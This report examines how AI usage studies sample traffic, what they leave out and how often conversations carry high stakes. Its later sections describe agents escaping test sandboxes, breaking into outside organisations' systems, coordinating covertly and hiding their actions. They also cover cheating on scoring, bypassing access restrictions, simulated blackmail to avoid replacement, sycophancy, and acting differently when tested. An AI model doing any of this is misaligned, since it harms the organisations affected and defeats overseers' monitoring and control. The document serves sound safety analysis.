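In its January announcement, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude.ai as capturing consumer use and the first-party API as mostly capturing business use. Within consumer use, OpenAI charts the work share of messages separately for each ChatGPT plan. A difference between free and paid plans could arise because people who use ChatGPT for their jobs have more reason to pay, or because paying brings higher limits or stronger models that make new kinds of work practical. Following people before and after they upgrade would help separate these explanations, especially if they upgraded because the price had changed and not because they had just started a demanding project.

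The February figures for Claude allow a rough estimate of how free and paid traffic differ. Paying users chose Opus for 55% of tasks in the broader category that includes software development and 45% in the one that includes tutoring. Anthropic reports that Claude.ai users generally chose it for only 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. These figures presumably include free accounts. If those accounts had no access to Opus, and if developers and tutors are typical of their broader categories, paying users supplied about 60% of the developer conversations (34/55) but only about a quarter of the tutoring ones (12/45). A study of paid accounts alone would therefore find a larger share of programming and a smaller share of tutoring than a study of all accounts.

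Usage on organizational accounts depends on the employer's decisions as well as the user's, because the employer chooses the product, pays for it and may tell staff to use it. Organizational users are far more likely than individual users to use Codex, but that could be because of their work, their employer's encouragement or both.

Access to advanced cyber abilities is narrower still. In 2026, restricted programmes give approved security teams abilities that the general product withholds, which can move some of the most sensitive requests out of general traffic. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests a day for working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), 800 from professional testers and 200 from other people. The testers then move 700 of their requests to a restricted programme. In general traffic, the count falls from 1,000 to 300, and the share from people who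 aren't professional testers rises from 20% to 67%. Although people still want the same things, an analyst who saw only the general traffic might conclude that interest in exploits had collapsed, or that the people asking had become more suspect.

Researchers would also learn little from the general traffic about how the model behaves when a tester uses it on a hospital's live network, because that work now happens in the restricted programme. Published figures will include it only if the developer samples that programme.

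### What the main studies leave out

| Study | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans | Organizational accounts, logged-out users, people who gave an age under 18, people who opted out of model training, deleted conversations, banned and deactivated accounts |
| OpenAI, Signals individual data | ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | Organizational accounts, Codex, minors, people who opted out of model training |
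| Johnston and colleagues | ChatGPT and Codex, including OpenAI's own staff | OpenAI's API and other companies' products |
| Anthropic, June Economic Index | Chat, Cowork and the first-party API, with some results for Claude Code | Claude bought through other companies' clouds |
| Anthropic's survey linked to usage | Claude users who responded | People who didn't respond or had fewer than five sessions |
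| WildChat | People who agreed to publish their conversations | Anyone unwilling to do so |

A developer's records also omit requests to models that people run on their own computers, because those requests never reach the developer. A hospital or law firm might choose such a model because its work is too confidential to send to another company. Large firms may buy Claude through the cloud company that already holds their data, and the first-party API figures would then exclude their requests. A developer's internal use is usually missing too, although OpenAI's Codex study reports staff use separately.

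One OpenAI document says that Signals leaves out users with a declared age under 18. Read literally, that rule keeps people who never gave their age. The guide to the first version of the data says that the messages came from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which would exclude those people.

Exclusions can also affect figures that appear to cover everybody. Chatterji and colleagues have an exact count of messages on all consumer plans, but they estimate the work share from a sample without minors or people who opted out of training. They apply that share to the full count to get 716 million work messages a day in June 2025. If the people missing from the sample sent 20% of all messages, and only 10% of their messages were for work, the true number would be about 625 million.

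### What reweighting can and can't repair

If a study includes too few people from some group, an analyst can give that group's conversations more weight. Suppose a request type makes up 4% of conversations in a group that supplies 20% of the traffic, and 2% in the rest. Its overall share is

0.20 × 4% + 0.80 × 2% = 2.4%

If the two groups were the same size, it would be

0.50 × 4% + 0.50 × 2% = 3%

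To calculate this from individual conversations, the analyst weights each one by its group's target share divided by its observed share. The weights are 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 for the smaller group and 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 for the larger. The adjustment makes the estimate less precise because the smaller group's conversations now count for more than the others. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where *w* is each conversation's weight. With 1,000 conversations, it falls to 640.

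OpenAI uses this method in Signals to correct for changes in how its systems record messages. If a day had 4% of the month's messages but supplied only 3% of the sample, each message from that day would count as 1.33 messages. No weight is higher than 1.5, and OpenAI reports that the overall effect is minor.

A badly unbalanced sample may need only a small correction if the groups in it differ modestly. Women made up 12% of Anthropic's survey sample, and their average share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's. Raising women to 50% of the sample would lower the overall average by about 2.8 points (0.38 × 7.3), if the difference between men and women stayed the same.

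The correction can be large for occupations. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the exposure scores to match US employment, the estimated relationship between exposure and employment shrank by 42% for scores based on Microsoft Copilot and by 93% for a score based on Claude conversations. The remaining Claude estimate could easily be zero. Before reweighting, the most exposed occupations included statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. Afterwards, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers took their place. In a hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme, 39% of the money would go to occupations that rank as exposed with one set of weights but not with the other.

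The reweighted scores don't show what cashiers ask Claude, though. The Claude-based score combines conversation shares with separate ratings of which tasks AI could do, and reweighting changes how much each occupation counts but keeps those ratings. Yin and Ogut point out that if a score is made only from conversation shares, reweighting it just gives each occupation's share of employment. Computer and mathematical jobs, for example, go from 32% of conversations to 3.4%, which is their share of employment and contains no information about AI use.

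Reweighting also assumes that the people in the sample resemble the rest of their group. Matching food preparation's share of employment would require counting each of its conversations about 12 times. Some of those conversations may come from café owners planning menus or students writing about kitchen hygiene, and reweighting would count them as evidence about line cooks. Yin and Ogut can adjust for the mix of occupations in the data, but they know of no representative source for adjusting the mix of tasks that people in each occupation bring to AI.

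Weighting can't correct for a group that is completely absent, because it would mean dividing the group's target share by its share of the sample, which is zero. An analyst could give extra weight to 18-year-olds to stand in for the minors missing from OpenAI's data, but that assumes minors make similar requests. Without such an assumption, the analyst can only give a range, as with the unseen agent product in the earlier coding example. If the missing group should make up 10% of all conversations and a request type accounts for 2.4% of everyone else's, that type's true share is between 2.2% and 12.2%. Sampling another million adults would make the 2.4% more precise but barely narrow the range.

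Reweighting a sample can't supply situations that never occur in the sampled product. If a chat app can't send payments, its records contain no cases in which the model paid the wrong person, and counting every conversation with a retired user ten times won't add any.

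## How often ordinary conversations carry high stakes

Ordinary chatbot conversations often involve something very important to the user, such as a contract, a job offer or a child's medicine. In spring 2026, about 8% of Claude.ai conversations involved a task that software rated as high-stakes. Signs of acute crisis are much rarer, but on a service with hundreds of millions of users, a small fraction of a percent can be more than a million people a week.

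### The stakes of the tasks people bring to Claude

The Stanford study of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026 is the most direct test of whether people use chatbots mainly for trivial things. Shao and colleagues had Claude write a sentence on each task's reversibility, visibility and impact, citing evidence from the conversation, before assigning the task to one of four tiers.

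Ephemeral tasks, such as writing personal notes, are private and easy to undo. Operational tasks, such as writing internal documentation, matter within a team. Consequential tasks, such as writing a delicate email to a client, affect outsiders or are hard to undo. High-stakes tasks, such as preparing a regulatory filing, are irreversible or could have major public, financial or legal effects.

No formula turns the three judgments into a tier. Suppose a baker asks for help replying to a landlord who wants to end her lease. The reply will go to an outsider and be hard to take back, so the task is at least consequential. It is high-stakes if losing the shop counts as a major financial effect, and careful readers could disagree about that.

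Shao and colleagues put 20% of tasks in the ephemeral tier, 24% in the operational, 44% in the consequential and 12% in the high-stakes. They print the full number of conversations beside these percentages, so it's easy to read the 12% as a share of everything. But they also report that 34% of conversations had no task to rate, and the four tiers add up to 100% without them. The percentages must therefore be shares of the other 66%, and high-stakes tasks make up

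0.66 × 12% ≈ 8%

of all conversations. The same conversion for the other tiers gives:

| Tier | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | 44% | 29% |
| High-stakes | 12% | 8% |
| No task to rate | – | 34% |

The study's appendix supports this reading. In answer to a separate question, Claude classified 19,447 conversations, or 7.8% of the total, as having a high-stakes task. Because Claude answered both questions, the agreement is better evidence about the denominator than about whether the tasks were high-stakes.

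The paper's headline figure is that 56% of the conversations it could assess were consequential or higher. That is 37% of all conversations, still far too many to call the traffic trivial.

High-stakes tasks are concentrated in legal and financial guidance, where they make up about 24% of tasks. Shao and colleagues also score each field by its average tier, from 0 for ephemeral to 3 for high-stakes. Legal and financial guidance averages 2.14, business support 1.75, career support 1.70 and software development 1.37. Coursework has the lowest average, 1.06. The average for all tasks, calculated from the four tiers, is about 1.5.

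Conversations get longer as the stakes rise, from 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones. People use Claude's output unchanged in 13% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 21% of ephemeral ones. They may be taking more care when the stakes are high, but a contract also needs more discussion than a birthday message. Longer conversations also give Claude more text in which to find evidence of high stakes.

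People substantially rework Claude's output in 60% of conversations in the consequential tier and 52% in the high-stakes tier. Shao and colleagues worry that this drop could mean weaker human oversight where it matters most. However, people mainly ask for explanations in 21% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 11% in the consequential tier, and asking what a clause means is also a way of checking it.

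### How far to trust the tiers

The tiers have had very little validation. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. At first the labels matched 56% of the time, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until all the labels matched. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers had adjusted the instructions to fit those ten conversations. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that is right 74% of the time would get all ten right about once in 20 attempts.

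They then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but only to check that the labels were spread across the categories. A classifier could pass that check and still put many conversations in the wrong tier.

The published examples show how easily a request can qualify for the upper tiers. The example of a consequential request is a school politics presentation about the Rohingya crisis, which qualifies because it has an audience, concerns a sensitive subject and affects a grade. The high-stakes example is a letter asking officials to stop a trademark registration, with blanks where the names should be, so it could be a real legal filing or a classroom exercise.

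The scale can also miss serious questions, because its instructions class question-and-answer exchanges that produce no deliverable, such as a document or code, as "no task". If Ruth Penhale had asked only whether her father could take ibuprofen with warfarin, her conversation might well have been among the 34% that got no rating. She also asked for a text to her brother, which would probably have put the conversation in a tier, but a low one, because a private text is easy to rewrite.

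Before it shared the results, Anthropic also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total. Even if all of them were high-stakes, including them would raise the share only to about 12%. But the removed conversations presumably included most of the requests for help with weapons or malware, so readers can learn almost nothing from the 8% about people who wanted to do serious harm.

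### Personal decisions and emotional support

Other studies count serious personal questions directly, whether or not they produce a document. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to handle a debt. It leaves out requests for facts or general opinions.

Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier found 37,657 requests for personal guidance among these 639,000, or about 6%. The filter presumably kept one conversation per person, so someone who asks Claude for advice every day counts no more than someone who asked once.

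Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Health guidance alone accounted for about 1.6% of the filtered sample, or one conversation in 63. Many of these requests must be minor, like asking which running shoes to buy for sore knees. Anthropic also found many that it considered high-stakes, including questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, but it didn't report the number.

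Some users told Claude they were asking it because they couldn't find or afford a professional. A wrong answer about a dose is more dangerous for them than for somebody who will see a pharmacist that afternoon. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned having sought support from friends, professionals or other sources. The rest may have had other support without mentioning it.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), looked for conversations with an emotional or psychological purpose, including advice about other people, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts and removed those about creating content, such as stories and blog posts. From the rest, it kept those a classifier judged to be emotional, except roleplay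 with fewer than four user messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample.

Companionship and roleplay together accounted for less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay for less than 0.1%. Anthropic attributes the latter figure partly to Claude's training, which discourages such roleplay. A companion app would presumably have a much higher rate, even with the same users. The counselling category also includes therapists who use Claude to write clinical notes.

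The 2.9% in 2025 and the 6% in 2026 come from studies that measured different things, so they don't show that people had doubled their use of Claude for personal matters. The second study would count a question about which debt to pay off first, which the first probably wouldn't. Only the first would count a lonely person who just wanted to talk. The later study also filtered for unique users, while the earlier one didn't analyse individual users.

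Neither study measures how often users are in danger. Anthropic notes that Claude often pushed back when people in counselling conversations said they intended to hurt themselves, but gives no count of such conversations.

### Signs of acute crisis on ChatGPT

The best-known estimates of acute crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI wrote guides to the signs of several kinds of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to estimate how often those signs appear in ChatGPT traffic.

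| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the middle row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The rows also overlap because one person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding them would count some people twice.

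In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Combining that figure with the rate for suicidal planning or intent gives

0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

The same calculation for psychosis or mania gives 560,000 users a week. These figures estimate how many users OpenAI's system would flag. Some flags will be false alarms, and false alarms can make up a large share of flags when the condition is this rare. OpenAI calls its analysis initial and warns that small differences in method can change the figures considerably. Multiplying the weekly totals by 52 could also count the same people repeatedly, since many of them may show these signs week after week.

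News coverage has sometimes misdescribed the rates. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes the 560,000 users as turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but someone who says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts may not think he needs help. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI counted them separately.

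Later coverage still relies on the October 2025 rate. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies it to 900 million users and gets 1.35 million people a week. The user count is reasonable, since OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February. But the extra 150,000 people come entirely from user growth, and the estimate is accurate only if the rate stayed the same while the models and their users changed.

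NPR's article also describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. Her parents, best friend and therapist hadn't known how serious her condition was, but she had been describing her struggles to ChatGPT for months, in conversations that run to nearly 1,800 pages. A weekly count of users would include a person in her position only once, however much she wrote.

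The rates don't show whether ChatGPT's protections work. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut by 65% the share of responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm, but the remaining failures can still affect many people. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of one such failure.

OpenAI's figures imply that more than a million users a week have conversations involving suicide or self-harm, but it doesn't rely on traffic alone to measure how its models respond. It also tests new models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about these subjects, chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses. The updated model met OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI notes that these results don't represent error rates in ordinary use.

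### Conversations that could mislead the user

A conversation can also become serious because of what the chatbot says. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They call people disempowered when an interaction leads those people to false beliefs, to moral judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values.

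The study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment, because researchers usually can't tell from a transcript what a person's values are or what they did afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. For false beliefs, a severe rating means Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly told users they were right about being stalked or spied on, and treated technical glitches and chance meetings as proof.

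Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The corresponding rates for moral judgments and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. The researchers also rated the user as severely vulnerable in about one conversation in 300, for reasons such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to the user's safety.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never come back to tell Claude, and people who still hold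 a false belief won't report it as false.

The severe rates are reported more precisely than the evidence supports. In the validation test, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a classifier could match that while rating every severe conversation as moderate. The initial filter also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, though correcting for that would raise the 0.076% rate only to about 0.085%.

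The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about health and fewer than 1% of those about software. Software made up around 40% of the sample, so if programming moved to Claude Code, the overall rate on Claude.ai would rise even if the rate for each subject stayed the same.

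Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from around June 2025. A change in subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within the six subjects where the problem was most common. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the group may have changed over the year. For example, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have had a reason to complain about them, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the rated ones.

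People gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to the average conversation. A company that looked for harmful conversations only among dissatisfied users would therefore miss many of them.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs and 300,000 with severe user vulnerability. These are conversations rather than people, and the estimates assume that the hypothetical chatbot has the same rates as Claude. A chatbot with different users, or one that agreed with them more readily, could have very different totals.

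### Why the rates can't be ranked directly

The rate of severe vulnerability on Claude (one in 300 conversations) is about twice the rate of suicidal planning on ChatGPT (0.15% of weekly users), but the two rates have different definitions and units. Severe vulnerability includes abuse and other crises as well as suicidal thoughts. The units also differ in how they count people who use a chatbot often. If a man has 20 conversations in a week and mentions a plan to kill himself in one of them, he counts fully towards the share of users, but only one of his 20 conversations counts towards the share of conversations. A weekly rate per user will therefore usually be higher than a rate per conversation for the same behaviour.

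The studies agree on rough orders of magnitude. Conversations about decisions that matter to the user make up several percent of consumer Claude traffic, and signs of acute crisis appear in well under 1% of conversations or weekly users on the services studied.

Some of these studies also measure how the model behaves. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or praised people too readily, in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. The 25% figure is useful evidence of how Claude treats someone who wants to hear that their partner is to blame. But in these chats Claude can only give advice, and the user decides whether to act on it. The figure doesn't show what Claude would do if it were running a company's payroll and could finish on time only by switching off the check that catches wrong payments.

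## High-stakes situations that traffic almost never contains

In 2025, Anthropic said it knew of no cases in real deployments, of its own models or anyone else's, of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model behaves like a trusted employee who starts working against the company. In Anthropic's simulations, models from every developer it tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. They generally chose an ethical option when one was available.

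Anthropic didn't say how often deployed models had faced such a choice. Its statement would have been true whether they had faced it many times and behaved well or had never faced it.

In 2026, developers disclosed a series of cases in which agents reached real organizations' systems without permission. Most happened during testing or training, so they don't clearly contradict the 2025 statement.

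### Six situations and why published figures rarely show them

A situation may be missing from published figures because it is rare in the world, because the product's limits prevent it, because the company removes such conversations before analysis, because it happens on a surface the study doesn't cover, or because nobody could recognise it from one request. The table applies these explanations to six situations, using invented examples.

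| Situation | Example | Likely causes of absence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent finds serious wrongdoing and has the means to act | An agent doing a care home's accounts finds that the manager is taking residents' savings, and it can email the regulator | Rare in the world; product limits in chat; unrecognisable from one request | Inferred |
| An instruction conflicts with the law or other people's safety, and the action can't be undone | A landlord tells an agent to erase tenants' complaints about a gas leak before an inspection | Unrecognisable from one request; unobserved surface | Inferred |
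| A model could exceed its authorised scope unnoticed | A coding agent repairing a booking page comes across a password for the payroll system | Unrecognisable from one request; unobserved surface | Reported for testing and internal use; inferred for customers |
| A model faces its own replacement or retraining | An agent sorting office email reads that a newer model will replace it on Friday | Rare in the world; unobserved surface | Inferred |
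| A capable actor seeks help with mass harm | A trained microbiologist asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily | Rare in the world; removed before analysis | Rarity inferred; removal reported |
| Many agents coordinate without human direction | Hundreds of agents with separate tasks start sharing answers on a web page | Product limits; unobserved surface | Limits inferred; surface reported |

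A chatbot without tools can discuss the theft at the care home but can't report it. Only an agent with access to both the accounts and email could do that. Anthropic sees the actions of its API customers' agents one at a time, and the evidence might be forty payments that each look like ordinary bookkeeping. Similarly, erasing the tenants' complaints would look like tidying an inbox to software that had no information about the gas leak, so instructions like the landlord's may not be rare.

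Aggregation thresholds hide isolated cases too. If only one care home in the sample had a manager who was stealing, the case would disappear or join a large cluster about bookkeeping. Serious situations can show up if enough customers send requests about them. One cluster in Anthropic's study of API actions consisted of agents responding to fire emergencies, though some of the emergencies may have been simulated.

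The payroll password is different because agents with broad access probably come across such opportunities often, but an agent's misuse of them is hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that every step of a long task can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

Companies replace models regularly, but an agent seldom has a reason to read about its own replacement. Developers retrain models internally, and usage studies rarely cover what happens there.

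Few people have both the skill and the wish to cause mass harm, and published figures would probably miss most of their requests, because studies leave out conversations that break the rules or come from banned accounts. A careful attacker would also hide the purpose of a request, so some of the remaining conversations might look like ordinary science. Restricted access programmes take some legitimate specialist work out of general traffic too.

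Most customers probably don't run enough agents for coordination between them to arise, since most Codex users outside OpenAI don't run even two at once. Developers presumably also keep different customers' agents apart. The known cases of coordination come from training and testing, where a developer may run hundreds of agents on shared equipment.

### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious disclosure, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a July evaluation of how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. The agents got out of their isolated test environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained limited private data. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its products or customers' data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model running with fewer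 safeguards than released models have.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI for six days and published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. According to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*, the investigators found that roughly 700 acted as a coordinated swarm in the breach and often tried to hide what they had done. No human directed them. One agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a message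 that told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

The agents were mostly stuck on problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it.

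An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand the significance of either. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it made the connection the next day. Fortune (2026) concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. A later Fortune article (2026) noted that OpenAI had set the terms of the outside review, which covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

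OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems in six of those runs. In each run, Claude's task was to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but Irregular, an outside testing company, had mistakenly left the connection open during set-up.

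The three Claude models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but continued, and it gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of it. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
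- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic warns against treating these cases as a controlled comparison. The two affected organizations it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's search also missed a fourth case. The Standard reports that this case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and went undetected until August.

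Other evaluations led to similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) describes two that involved outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for a simulated attack and identified 19 events in which the agents went beyond the exercise. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the institute's testing. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

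In the other incident, at Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Google had a similar problem in May. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* reports that Gemini accessed three companies' systems during an evaluation that was mistakenly connected to the internet and gave its fictional target a real company's domain name. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organizations during evaluations.

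The people affected often don't find out for themselves. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that AI agents had entered Indian organizations' live systems during research and testing. According to Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*, the developers had reported the incidents voluntarily, and none of the organizations had detected them.

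WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers, noticed an intrusion in October when it traced an unusual number of queries to an internal sales tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher later came forward and said their own benchmark test had caused it. If the AI agent used a commercial model through an API, the model's developer may have received the agent's requests as ordinary customer traffic. A usage study could then count an evaluation as customer use without anyone realising.

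### Incidents in training and everyday use

The messages in the Hugging Face case began during training in May. OpenAI believes the behaviour developed from training that allowed agents to work together, and severe forms of it became more common during one training run.

Agents also used public websites to communicate. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, says that models OpenAI was training exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks while working on a web research benchmark. Outside researchers discovered the messages and inferred that OpenAI had found the activity and shut the agents down, because it stopped suddenly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited one of the wikis. Reuters later identified more than ten other sites in *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), but said that this activity didn't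 amount to hacking.

OpenAI also found problems in its own staff's use. It gave employees limited access to a model designed to work for long periods, then paused that access after seeing behaviour that its earlier tests hadn't caught. In one internal evaluation, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The rules of the public competition it was working on required entrants to submit their results to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Although nobody had asked it to attack anything, the model followed those rules and got around the restrictions on outside access to post there.

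OpenAI then began monitoring whole sequences of actions and replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It missed some cases that OpenAI judged minor, including one in which the model tried to enter other employees' computers without a good reason. OpenAI restored limited access and says it has seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

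A March incident at Meta also came from internal use. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* describes an engineer who asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted a wrong answer on an internal forum without the engineer's permission. An employee acted on it, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorised staff for about two hours, though the agent itself didn't break into anything. Meta said that nobody had mishandled any user data.

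The origin of two other OpenAI incidents is less clear. In one, AI Central reports that an agent accessed public and non-public files in the Australian Medicare statistics database. OpenAI told the Australian authorities in September, three months after detecting the activity. AI Central links the case to research tasks, which could have come from training, evaluation or customers.

In the other, 53 images that users had uploaded ended up on public hosting sites, and OpenAI has confirmed that its agents put them there. It can't match the images to the accounts they came from. This may be because OpenAI separated the images from the accounts before using them in training, but the images could also have come from customers' own sessions.

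One case clearly comes from everyday use. Summer Yue, who works on safety at Meta, said in February that an OpenClaw agent she was using deleted her entire inbox, even though she had told it to ask before taking any action. NDTV's brief mention of the episode relies on her account. A study of single actions might not count the deletion as a failure, because deleting email looks routine unless the analysis includes her instruction to ask first.

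### How much the incidents say about customer use

These incidents suggest that usage reports are the wrong place to look for this kind of behaviour, because most of the incidents happened in evaluations, training or internal work, which published traffic studies largely leave out. Developers' own monitoring also had gaps. Anthropic says that its security work before the summer had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

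Known cases may also be concentrated in testing partly because people looked there. Anthropic could search 141,006 evaluation runs for one kind of failure because the transcripts didn't come from private customers. Privacy rules make a similar search of customer conversations harder, and a study that groups conversations by topic isn't designed to find agents exceeding their permissions. Developers also can't rely on victims to complain, since many of the affected organizations hadn't noticed anything.

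On the other hand, testers had created unusual conditions by telling agents to attack, reducing the safeguards, setting problems that might be impossible and repeating the tests many thousands of times. Anthropic says that security evaluations are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles. It also says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour described in its three July disclosures. The rate of six runs in 141,006 is therefore not an estimate of how often customers' agents break into systems.

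But those conditions can also occur outside testing, since customers can give an agent an impossible task, describe its limits badly or connect it to the wrong system. Some of Anthropic's partners use Claude Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards. The OpenAI model that posted to GitHub was doing research, which is closer to what a customer might request than a hacking exercise is. Safeguards that detect malware wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from publishing a company's results in the wrong place.

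In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. By the end of August, it was blaming both poor operational security and two alignment problems: Claude tended to explain away evidence that its targets were real, and it was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Either of these problems could cause trouble in ordinary work. To finish a batch of invoices, an agent might explain away signs that a supplier's new bank details are fraudulent.

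An experiment supports the idea that training can produce this recklessness. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked systems belonging to the developer and to others. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This is good evidence, though only from simulations, that rewarding cheating can lead to much more serious behaviour.

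The incidents therefore show that some models will exceed their authority to complete a task, even when they have identified the problem in their reasoning. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in customer traffic, and so is the lack of known customer cases.

Constructed tests can examine these situations, but their realism is hard to judge. Anthropic says such a test is relevant only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment and the model would behave the same way there. Models may act differently if they recognise a test. In the 2025 simulations, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. In July 2026, Mythos 5 did the reverse and attacked real systems after deciding they were simulated. So testers can't assume that a model will behave either better or worse when it thinks it is being tested.

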